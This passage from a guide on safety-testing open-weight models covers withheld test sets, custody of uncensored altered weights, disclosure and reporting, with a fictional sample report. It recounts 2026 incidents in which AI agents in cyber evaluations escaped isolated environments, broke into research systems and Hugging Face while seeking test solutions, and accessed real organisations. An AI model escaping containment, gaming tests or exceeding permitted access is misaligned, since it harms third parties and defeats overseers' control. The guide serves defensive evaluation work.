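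This removes the most obvious clue, but the requests themselves may still look like test questions. Ghosh and colleagues note that features such as a typical length can give test prompts away, and they compared the length of their prompts with that of real users' messages. A model may also recognise a public question from its training data, whether or not the question was labelled there. Using new and withheld questions makes this less likely but can't rule out recognition.

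### Is a labelled set a shopping list?

A file of harmful requests sorted by hazard might save a malicious person some work, and they could use severity labels to decide where to start. For most kinds of harm this adds little, since anyone who wants to commit fraud, for example, can think of the questions without help. The answers usually matter more than the questions, and a set can leave them out, as Dombrowski and colleagues did with their questions about weapons and cyberattacks.

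The objection is stronger for specialised subjects, where knowing what to ask takes expertise. It also applies to multiple-choice sets, which contain the right answers. Li and colleagues accept that a set made directly from sensitive information would make attackers more capable, so they published proxies instead. These proxies, the WMDP questions, were meant to help developers measure and remove hazardous knowledge, but Wallace and colleagues used some of them to train a model to be more dangerous. They did so only as a test, but an attacker could do the same.

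Withholding more questions makes scores harder to check, because outsiders can't verify a score on questions they have never seen. Li and colleagues created a public set partly because the existing private tests were holding back research. A reasonable compromise is to publish the categories, the number of questions in each and the grading rules for the whole set, and to withhold questions only at the highest level of severity.

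### What "for safety evaluation" permits

The label "for safety evaluation" on a file describes its makers' intended use. It doesn't authorise anyone to run the test, alter a model or obtain the withheld questions. Anyone can download a public set, including people who plan to use it for something else. Someone who asks for withheld questions still needs a claim of authorisation that the holder can check.

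Some AILuminate prompts imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and claims to be a safety researcher in order to get a harmful answer. A model fails if it accepts the claim and helps. The person in charge of a withheld set should be at least as hard to persuade as a model that passes.

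## Keeping an altered model from becoming a usable uncensored release

Testers have to guard the altered model more closely than the withheld test questions. Someone who obtains the questions still needs a model that will answer them, and the altered model will answer those and any others the person thinks of. Testers also have to decide which of the test's by-products, such as small files and long transcripts, could do similar damage.

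### What counts as a usable uncensored variant

A usable uncensored variant is an altered model that people outside the test can run without its safeguards, or enough material for them to rebuild one easily. The definition depends on what a recipient could do, not on the file's size or the tester's intentions. The table applies this definition to five things a tester might share.

| What the tester shares | Can the recipient get answers to new harmful requests? | Can the tester withdraw it? | Usable uncensored variant? |
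| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full altered weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| A small add-on file | Yes, with a copy of the original model | No | Yes, if the original is public |
| A hosted endpoint | Yes | Yes, by closing it | Yes, while it is open |
| A set of harmful outputs | No | No | Usually not |
| A table of scores | No | No | No |

An add-on file holds only the changes to a model, and the recipient applies it to their own copy of the original. Anyone can download the original of an open-weight model once it is released, so an outsider who obtains the file earlier can use it from release day. Someone who tests a model before release should therefore guard the add-on file as closely as the full weights.

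A hosted endpoint lets people send requests to an altered model on the tester's own machines. They can't copy the weights, and the tester can limit what they ask or cut them off. The endpoint still counts as a usable uncensored release because it gives people the answers they would want from an uncensored model. A service that runs a fixed list of questions and returns only the scores would not count, and a second laboratory could use such a service to check a result.

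Harmful outputs can fall outside the definition of a usable uncensored release, because nobody can use them to get answers to new questions. They can still be unfit to publish, since a correct answer about a weapon may be dangerous without the model. A very large collection might also help somebody alter another model, which makes it closer to material for rebuilding one. A score table is much less risky. It might help an attacker choose between models, but the attacker would still have to do all the work of altering one.

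The word "easily" in the definition is vague. A tester can make it more precise by estimating how much work the material would save the attacker in the threat model. If an amateur would need two weeks to alter the original, and the tester's files cut that to an afternoon, the tester has in effect released the altered model. The same files save little work for an expert who could alter the original in an afternoon anyway, but there are many more amateurs than experts.

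### Custody from the first copy to the last

Custody starts with making the smallest alteration that answers the question, because a model that was never made can't leak. To find out what skill the refusals were hiding, a team can test a copy with the refusals removed, without teaching it anything new. Training in a dangerous subject is needed only for questions about the worst case, such as the one OpenAI asked about gpt-oss.

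Hossain and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials. A team that kept every altered model from a search that size would have thousands to guard. It could instead delete most of them as soon as it had scored them, and keep the worst one until it had retested it on new questions.

The team then needs an isolated machine. For a model that only answers written questions, the simplest option is a computer with no network connection. Cyber tests are harder to isolate because the model often works as an agent, meaning it can run programs and use other tools to carry out a task.

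The Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments* in November 2026 for organisations that test AI models, including those that reduce or disable a model's safeguards to see its full cyber skills. It advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends giving the agent few permissions and short-lived credentials that can be quickly revoked, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's built-in safeguards, a warning that matters even more when testers have removed those safeguards.

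Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar interim advice in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The centre recommends blocking network connections by default and separating the place where an agent runs programs from the service that runs the model. This separation also helps protect altered weights, because an agent that gets out of its workspace doesn't immediately reach the weights file.

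Both governments are mainly concerned with what an agent does. A tester with altered weights also has to stop people from taking the file. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of a software company points out that the RAND Corporation's five security levels for model weights cover theft, not whether a test environment can contain an agent. A good rating for one is no evidence about the other. For a model without tools, the problem is mostly theft, but a model that can use a network also has to be contained.

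Only named people should have access to the altered weights, and their access should end when they leave the project. Each person should have their own account, because a shared password could let in people who aren't on the list. Logs should record who opens or copies the weights, and someone who isn't running the test should review the logs regularly.

A no-upload rule has to cover private uploads, because automatic backups, shared drives and private repositories all put a copy on somebody else's computer, where a changed setting or a break-in could expose it. Hugging Face, which offers private storage as well as public pages, had a break-in in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with public models.

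On the end date in the custody plan, the team deletes the altered weights, the intermediate versions, any add-on files and all backups, along with training material that would make the model easy to rebuild. Two people sign a record of what they deleted and when. The record can include each file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. If a suspicious model later appears online, the team can compare fingerprints without having kept the altered model. A match almost certainly means the files are the team's, but a mismatch doesn't rule that out, because compressing a model changes its fingerprint.

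The evaluator should keep the scores, logs and settings after it deletes the altered weights. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a hypothetical case in which an evaluator discovers three months later that it had set up a test environment wrongly. The customer will want to know whether its tests ran in that environment. The evaluator can answer only if it kept a record of what it ran, with which settings and on whose approval.

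Deleting the weights can also be the wrong choice after an incident, because they may be evidence. The team can instead encrypt them, withdraw everyone's ordinary access and set a new date for deciding what to do with them.

### The failures of July 2026

A machine that a custody plan describes as isolated may not be isolated in practice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute all disclosed that models in cyber tests had acted against real organisations. The models were running with reduced safeguards, but none of the tests involved altered open weights.

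At OpenAI, models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure, then into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the solutions to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to its models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

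Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but that the company still did not understand what this meant for containment when it dealt with a related incident on 5 July.

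OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't applied it to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company had improved its monitoring with hindsight during the investigation, so the estimate may be generous.

Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. It also tightened access to weights generally, began building more isolated test environments, and required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

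In October OpenAI also switched off live internet access while training its most advanced models. It considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, discloses that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company found the incidents in six of the 141,006 past test runs it reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside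 company that provided the test environment.

SC Media notes that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Irregular, a contractor, later said that its customers' disclosures all came from one fault in one test scenario, which it has fixed. That one fault had therefore affected several evaluations.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. Before resuming, it added an automatic check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

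In the British case, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, so isolation did not fail. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests.

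### What carries over to altered open weights

Anthropic's case shows that a statement in the instructions doesn't confirm that a machine is isolated. Before a team loads an altered open-weight model, someone who didn't set up the machine should try to reach the outside world from it, and should try again after every change to the network. A team that hires a contractor should ask for the results of this check, not just a promise of isolation.

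OpenAI's case shows that a warning does little good unless it reaches someone who can stop the test. In a small laboratory, one person may run the experiment, read the logs and decide whether to continue. That person has an interest in finishing, so the plan should allow a colleague to stop the experiment too.

OpenAI reports that agents in the Hugging Face break-in also made an unauthorised copy of some private evaluation data in a public dataset on the site. An agent that can upload data can also upload model weights if it has access to them. An altered model with tools and a network connection should therefore have no access to its own weights file.

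Much of the rest doesn't apply to an ordinary modification test. A small altered model that answers multiple-choice questions on a disconnected computer can't break into other systems, so its testers don't need a security team on call. The bigger concern is that a colleague could copy the model onto a memory stick.

But the more capable cases may not stay rare. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that two closed models with their cyber safeguards disabled got through a hardened simulated network in every completed run. If open models keep trailing closed ones by some months, people testing altered copies will need isolation that can withstand models with similar skill.

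### After a leak

On 28 July the AI Security Institute noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems, and it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what had happened. Stopping an agent ends its attack, but if the data were altered weights, even cutting the connection that quickly would do nothing about a copy somebody had already downloaded.

A leak plan has to start when the team suspects a leak, before anyone is sure. It should list the people who can disconnect the machine, including at night, and the credentials they will replace. It should also list whom the team will tell, which should always include the accountable body and the developer, and also a government agency if the copy was trained in biology or hacking. If the model appears on a public site, the team asks the site to remove it.

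That site will most likely be Hugging Face. Its content policy forbids some altered models, but thousands were still publicly listed there in 2026. The published counts don't show whether Hugging Face allows most of these models or fails to enforce its rules against them, and they exclude any models it had already removed.

A platform may not remove a leaked model just because it is uncensored. It would help if the tester explained that the file leaked from a controlled test and described any dangerous training the model received. The licence may also help if it forbids removing safeguards, as Llama 4's does. Once the new British offence is in force, it will give the platform a strong reason to remove an image model adapted to produce child abuse images.

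Removal is worth requesting even though it doesn't delete existing copies. It stops new downloads from the place where the model is easiest to find, and most people looking for uncensored models probably won't search much further.

### Is withholding pointless?

With thousands of altered models already public, all this care can look like theatre. The argument against withholding goes roughly as follows:

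1. Anyone who wants an uncensored model can already download one.
2. Another copy therefore gives attackers nothing new.
3. Withholding has a cost, because other researchers can't check the result and defenders can't use the model.
4. So testers who withhold their altered models do some harm and no good.

The first premise is true of ordinary altered models, and increasingly so. NPR reported in May 2026 that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise but has recently become far more accessible. The second premise doesn't follow, because altered models aren't all interchangeable.

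Publishing an altered copy of a small, old model adds little risk if the copy has only lost its refusals, because other people can easily make the same one. The risk is greater if testers have trained the copy to excel at biology. It may also be greater for a very large new model, which few people have the equipment to alter. Somebody else might well publish an altered version later, but a delay of some months is worthwhile if defenders use the time.

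A tester's copy may also be more useful to downloaders than an anonymous one that behaves the same way, because they can't easily tell which altered models work well and which the alteration has damaged. A tester who publishes a model with its scores gives them that information.

The third premise needs more care, because the case for open weights is easily confused with a case for uncensored copies. In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter supporting open weights. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had already listed benefits of openness in 2024: a wider range of researchers and developers, a less concentrated market, and the ability to use a model without sharing data with another company. The original weights provide all of these benefits, so a tester who keeps an altered copy private does not reduce them.

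Defenders provide a better argument for models that don't refuse. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the material consisted of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. It says that AI let it do in hours work that would usually take days, and it advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before they need one.

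This is good evidence that open weights help defenders, but much weaker evidence for publishing uncensored copies. Hugging Face doesn't mention altering GLM-5.2, so the model may have done the job with its ordinary safety training intact. The company also says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Vetting may take some effort, as TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

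Other defenders may also find that an open-weight model refuses their requests. They could alter a private copy if the licence permits it, or ask a developer for access to a hosted model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the incident, which was late for the investigation, and a small company may struggle to get the same access. The remedy is to admit defenders faster, because releasing such a model publicly would help attackers just as much.

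The case for withholding an altered model is that testers can still publish it later, but can't recall it once they have. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes the same point about open-weight releases in general. When testers are unsure how much harm a copy might do, waiting keeps both options open. This argument is weaker for more ordinary copies because there is less harm to avoid, but people also have less need for those particular copies.

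That particular copy may matter only for checking the result, since repeating the training can produce a different model. The tester can let a second laboratory run its own questions on the original machine under supervision. If the laboratory needs the weights, it can take them under the same custody plan, with its own named people and the same deletion date. This involves some paperwork for both teams but doesn't require them to release the model publicly.

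## Reporting results without giving a recipe

A team can report a modification test in detail and keep its method private, because most of what readers need to judge the test wouldn't help them repeat the alteration. Publishing the method could let strangers rebuild the altered weights, even if the team guards its own copy well. But if the report leaves out nearly everything, nobody can tell whether the result is right.

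### What each item in a report is for

Testers can ask what a reader would do with each item in a draft. Someone judging the result wants to know whether the attack was a serious one, whether the testers measured its effect properly, and what they compared it with. To repeat the alteration, a reader needs the training material, the settings and the software.

| Item | Does it help readers judge the result? | Does it help them repeat the alteration? |
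| --- | --- | --- |
| The assumed attacker's skill, money, data and time | Yes | Hardly |
| What the testers actually spent | Yes | Slightly, since it tells them the price |
| The model version, and the test sets with their versions | Yes | No |
| Numbers of questions, attempts and repeats, with margins of error | Yes | No |
| Baselines, such as experts or other altered models | Yes | No |
| Refusals, failed answers and harmful answers, counted separately | Yes | No |
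| Who reviewed the work and what they saw | Yes | No |
| Training material, settings and software | Yes, if they are experts | Yes |
| Harmful answers in full | A little | No, but some are dangerous in themselves |

A durability score means little unless the report also says how much the testers spent. Testers may hesitate to publish that figure, because a reader who learns that an alteration cost $200 knows it is worth trying. But it is already common knowledge that removing refusals is cheap, and an attacker still has to work out what to spend the money on. A rounded figure, such as "under $500", is almost as useful to honest readers as the exact one.

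If a team tried 30 alterations and 26 achieved little, the report should give both numbers so that readers can judge how hard the team looked. A list of the 26 failures would save an attacker weeks of unsuccessful attempts, so the team should treat the list as part of the method and leave it out of the public report.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Existing reporting standards are for ordinary evaluations, so testers who modify models have to adapt them. The most detailed is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, the steps testers took to draw out the model's abilities, the scores, the baselines and the interpretation.

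A reader can use the checklist to score a developer's report, awarding a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. For example, a report earns half a point for giving a margin of error, and the full point if it also clearly states how many times the testers ran the test.

Some of the criteria matter particularly when the weights have been changed. Developers should state which safeguards were active and how far refusals affected the results, for instance by reporting how many questions the model refused. They should also disclose when they tested only a version with weakened safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues note that such versions sometimes score lower than the originals, so a poor score may be the result of a clumsy alteration.

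They also want developers to say what a score would mean, ideally before running the test. In one of their invented examples, a developer decides that a laboratory test score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence of expert skill, and the developer would need to run harder tests.

One criterion from McCaslin and colleagues would be hazardous if a modification tester followed it exactly. For full marks, a developer must describe any fine-tuning data, the limits on computing and the sampling settings, which together make up much of a recipe. However, the developer may leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report.

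STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score full marks by describing a very weak attack honestly and completely. Readers would at least have enough information to notice the weakness.

In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, sorts the information from biological tests by who should see it.

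| Audience | What the Forum would generally share with them |
| --- | --- |
| The public | The research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and a general account of fine-tuning |
| People responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer | Specific weaknesses, training data and private question sets |

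Many of the experts thought developers should describe their fine-tuning publicly, but there wasn't enough agreement for the Frontier Model Forum to recommend it. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing how much effort the fine-tuning took, such as the number of hours spent. The Forum issued the brief in March 2025, and its *Publications* page listed no replacement in September 2026.

The Forum and McCaslin and colleagues differ mainly over what to do when in doubt about publishing a detail. McCaslin and colleagues expect a developer to publish it unless it is sensitive, while the Forum would share it widely only with high confidence that it is harmless. For example, McCaslin and colleagues want a public description of the attacker, but the Forum keeps fully specified threat models within trusted networks. A tester can satisfy both by publishing the attacker's skill, money and time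 without setting out a plan of attack.

Government guidance is less specific. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards institute, advises developers to publish as much about their data and methods as they can "without introducing risks to public safety". This is sensible, but each developer must decide which details are safe to publish. A year later NIST's AI centre, CAISI, asked for comments on a draft about benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

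*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The Network, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, wants evaluators to keep full logs, record the versions and settings they used, and document whether safeguards were on and how they tried to bypass them. But the guidance excludes red teaming and safeguard tests, and doesn't specify who may read these records. A modification tester can follow the advice by keeping the records and showing them only to reviewers.

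Even the harmless parts of a report are easy to get wrong. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can misstate their uncertainty. In a modification test, a margin of error based only on the variation between questions leaves out the variation between repeated runs, so readers also need the results of those runs.

### High-level accounts and published code

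OpenAI published a general account of how it altered gpt-oss but withheld the altered weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the account might inform attackers, but believe the benefits of openness outweigh this risk because they shared only "high-level details". They offer no evidence for this judgement, but it is plausible. The well-funded attacker they had in mind could probably work out the general approach anyway, and an amateur couldn't do much with a summary. The drawback is that outsiders can't repeat the test.

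Researchers who build benchmark toolkits often release their code, including the parts that modify models. Other teams can then run the same tests on new models, compare defences under the same conditions and look for mistakes. Releasing the code usually adds little risk, because these toolkits mostly collect methods that are already published.

Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in TAR and RepNoise by rerunning the attacks on them. Nobody could have found those weaknesses from a written summary, which is a strong argument for releasing code.

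OpenAI and the toolkit makers may both be right, because software that removes refusals from small public models helps attackers far less than a tested method for making a large model better at biology.

A team that doesn't want to release all its software can often publish only the part that sends the questions to the model, grades the replies and calculates the margins of error. That part doesn't change any weights, and publishing it lets outsiders find mistakes in the measurement.

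How much secrecy hinders checking also depends on what the team claims. If a developer says that its safeguards survive a $10,000 attack, outsiders can refute this by finding an attack that works within that budget, even if they don't know what the developer tried. To check a tester's claim that an alteration makes a model dangerous, outsiders need access to the method or the altered model, because if they fail to make the model dangerous themselves, they may have tried the wrong alteration. Alarming results are therefore the hardest to check when details are withheld, but testers also have the best reasons to withhold those details.

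### Checking a result without publishing the method

Three arrangements allow somebody else to check the work, and each can miss something.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential review, in which outsiders read the full method and logs | A weak attack, poor grading or an exaggerated conclusion | A result that wouldn't occur again |
| Vetted replication, in which a second laboratory repeats the alteration | A lucky run or faulty software | A better alteration that neither team tried |
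| Independent re-run, in which a second laboratory puts its own questions to the altered model | Badly chosen questions or a biased grader | A false account of how the testers made the model or what it cost |

Confidential review is the easiest option to arrange. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their evaluations with national AI safety institutes and other outside organisations. The public then depends on what the reviewer is allowed to say. METR, for instance, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of the gpt-oss test. Reviewers should therefore state what they saw, what they asked for and didn't get, who paid for the review, and whether the developer could change the text.

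For replication, the two laboratories need a safe way to pass on the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes a channel that Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted under a March 2025 agreement. The companies share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and ways of bypassing safeguards, and may use it only for safety and security, including evaluations. The Forum reports that the sharing has led to concrete improvements, but doesn't say what they were.

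In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* also announced plans to develop and share safety material too sensitive to publish. The pilot doesn't include universities, or the Chinese companies that make many of the leading open-weight models, although the Forum wants to admit more companies and explore sharing with governments. For now, a university team that wants its results replicated has to find a willing laboratory and share the method with it on the same terms as the altered weights.

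A laboratory can have its results independently checked without sharing its method. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a 2026 programme in which NIST tests models on data they haven't encountered, starting with models that handle both images and text. A second laboratory could test an altered model in much the same way, using its own questions during a supervised visit, without receiving the weights or the recipe.

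Confidential review is probably enough for a routine test of a model that is already public. A re-run is worth the extra effort if a developer will use the result to decide whether to publish a model. Replication involves handing over the most hazardous material, so it makes sense mainly when a surprising result might be due to luck or a software fault.

### Why the rules of software security fit badly

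Someone who finds a flaw in software usually tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix, and publishes the details once users have had a chance to install it. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The delay is worthwhile because the fix makes the flaw much less useful to attackers by the time they read about it.

A developer can't recall or repair model weights after publishing them. It can release a new model with stronger safeguards, but people who want to remove the safeguards can use the old one instead.

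In its tiers, the Forum advises against disclosing findings that point to an exploitable weakness until somebody has fixed it. For an open-weight model, this could mean never disclosing them. The Forum also suggests that details of specific weaknesses could be shared more widely after a set period, such as 12 months, which suits open weights better. By then newer models will often have overtaken the old one, so the score will be less useful to attackers. But the method may also work on the newer models, so the tester may have to keep it private for longer than the score.

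A shorter delay is useful only if somebody acts during it. A developer that hasn't published the weights can hold them back, and one that is training a successor can change the training data. Hosting sites can prepare to remove altered copies, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can tighten their screening of orders. Testers should ask the people they notify how they will use the time, and set the publication date to match. If nobody can name a use for it, waiting mostly keeps the public uninformed.

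Coordinated disclosure works when an altered model finds a flaw in other software, such as a web browser, because the software's maker can fix it. The tester should report the flaw in the usual way and leave its details out of any paper until users have the fix.

### Whom to tell, and when

NIST's draft advises developers to publish a policy on how outsiders should report flaws in a model, and to offer a safe harbour to researchers who follow it. The draft counts weaknesses in safeguards as flaws, so refusals that are easy to remove appear to qualify. But most developers of open-weight models already know that people can remove them. How urgently a tester should notify anyone depends on what the altered model can do.

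| Result | Whom to tell before publishing | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A public model loses its refusals but adds little to what attackers can already get | The developer, as a courtesy | A week or two before publication |
| A public model becomes clearly more dangerous than existing ones | The developer and a government AI institute | As soon as the tester has checked the result |
| An unreleased model becomes clearly more dangerous than existing ones | The developer and, if the tester's agreement allows, a government AI institute | At once, before any further checks |
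| Dangerous altered copies are already online | The hosting site, the developer and a government AI institute | At once |

The developer needs the model version, the scores and a description of the tests. It may also need the method if it is going to change a future model, and the tester can send that separately over a secure channel. The first message should give a publication date. The developer can correct errors of fact before then, but it shouldn't be able to veto publication, and the date should stand if it doesn't reply.

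The Forum's 2026 brief distinguishes sharing information from reporting an incident. Sending test results counts as sharing information if nobody has been harmed and no altered copy of the model has leaked. A leak of the altered model is an incident, which testers in some countries may have a legal duty to report. The Forum warns that organisations will share less if doing so can trigger regulatory duties. If the tester says at the outset that the message concerns a controlled test and that nothing has leaked, the recipient can more easily send it to the right people.

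### A short report on an invented test

The following report is fictional, as are the models in it.

> We tested Larch 30B, version 1.1, an open-weight model released in March. We assumed an attacker who can program but has no training in biology, and who has two weeks and $2,000. We trained the model further to remove its refusals, but taught it no biology. We made 30 attempts over 60 working hours, at a computing cost of $1,400, and used a separate set of 200 requests to choose the most harmful version. We then used 300 new biology requests from a withheld set, version 1.2. Larch as released refused 282, gave useful harmful answers to 3 and failed on 15. Altered Larch refused 21, gave useful harmful answers to 96 (32%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 37%) and failed on 183. Alder 70B, the most capable older open model that we know of, gave useful harmful answers to 90 (30%) after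 the same treatment. Five repeats of the alteration gave rates between 26% and 34%. Larch's score on a general test fell from 71% to 70%. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched those of a panel of biologists on 54 of a sample of 60 (Cohen's kappa 0.77). Before testing, we decided to report a material increase in risk if altered Larch beat altered Alder by more than ten percentage points. It led by two, with a margin of error of about seven points. We conclude that Larch adds little for this attacker. A better-funded attacker might get more out of it, and all our requests were in English. A government AI institute read our full method and logs and confirmed our account of the alteration and its cost, but did not repeat the work. The developer saw the results two weeks before publication and corrected one date. We have deleted the altered models.

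The team left out four things.

| Left out | Why | Who has seen it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training material, settings and software | A reader could use them to make the same model quickly | The institute |
| Which of the 30 attempts failed | The list would save an attacker from dead ends | The institute |
| The 300 requests | Developers could train on them, and some ask for things an amateur wouldn't think of | The institute and the owner of the set |
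| The 96 useful harmful answers | Some are dangerous without the model | The institute, and the biologists for their sample |

Readers of this report can still argue that 30 attempts were too few, that Alder was the wrong comparison, or that ten points was too generous a limit. But they can't judge how hard the requests were, so the team could add a redacted example. McCaslin and colleagues do this with an invented question, blacking out the pathogen and the property under discussion but leaving enough for a reader to see how complex the task is. They also state that the question is of roughly average difficulty.

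Readers may also work out that $1,400 for 30 attempts is about $47 each, and an attacker who knew which attempt worked would need to pay for only that one. Withholding the method won't stop a determined attacker, but it makes them pay for the search, and it may deter someone with only $50 and an evening to spend.

### When the score itself is the hazard

Leaving out the method doesn't help if the result is dangerous on its own. Imagine the same team tests Birch 8B, another fictional model, small enough to run on a laptop. After one cheap alteration, Birch gives useful answers to 210 of the 300 requests, or 70%, compared with 30% for Alder. Anyone who reads that sentence knows which model to download and has a reason to download it before somebody removes it.

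The Forum's guidance supports both naming Birch and withholding its name. It says evaluators can name a model that is already publicly available, as Birch is, because outside experts may then be able to help with the problem. It also says they should not publish a model's identity if the results reveal an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, as Birch's results do.

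Initially, publishing Birch's name probably helps attackers more than defenders. Ordinary users of Birch are in no special danger, since the threat comes from other people's altered copies. The argument for naming it is that secrecy protects the developer from embarrassment and leaves everyone else unable to respond, so hosting sites might go on promoting Birch and other companies might build on it. But the team can privately warn the main hosting sites, the developer and the government.

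The team could publish the score without naming the model, attributing it only to "one of eight models". This works only if readers can't identify the model. If the team lists all eight and gives exact scores for seven, readers can identify the eighth. The Forum mentions that researchers may publish only the overall risk level when a model crosses a danger threshold, while some experts want more openness when evaluators claim that a model lacks a capability. Both suggestions are reasonable, but if teams follow both, readers will learn to take a short report as a sign that the model is dangerous.

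A team can avoid some of this by deciding how to report its results before it has any. It might decide to describe every model publicly as below, close to or above the best existing open model, and to give exact scores only to reviewers. "Above" would still attract attention to Birch, but readers wouldn't know whether it led by 8 points or 40. If even that would reveal too much, the team can delay the whole comparison, including the reassuring results.

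Once altered copies of Birch are popular online and people are discussing how useful they are, attackers already know about the model. Withholding its name then mainly keeps it from defenders, so the team should publish it. If Birch's weights aren't public yet, the team should tell the developer what it found immediately and publish nothing until the developer has decided what to do about the release.

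Birch's developer shouldn't decide how long the name is withheld, because it benefits commercially from every extra week. The government institute is better placed to decide, although it may be too cautious, since people will blame it for a disaster but rarely for a delay. The team can ask the institute to review the decision every three months and give a written reason each time it wants the name withheld for longer.
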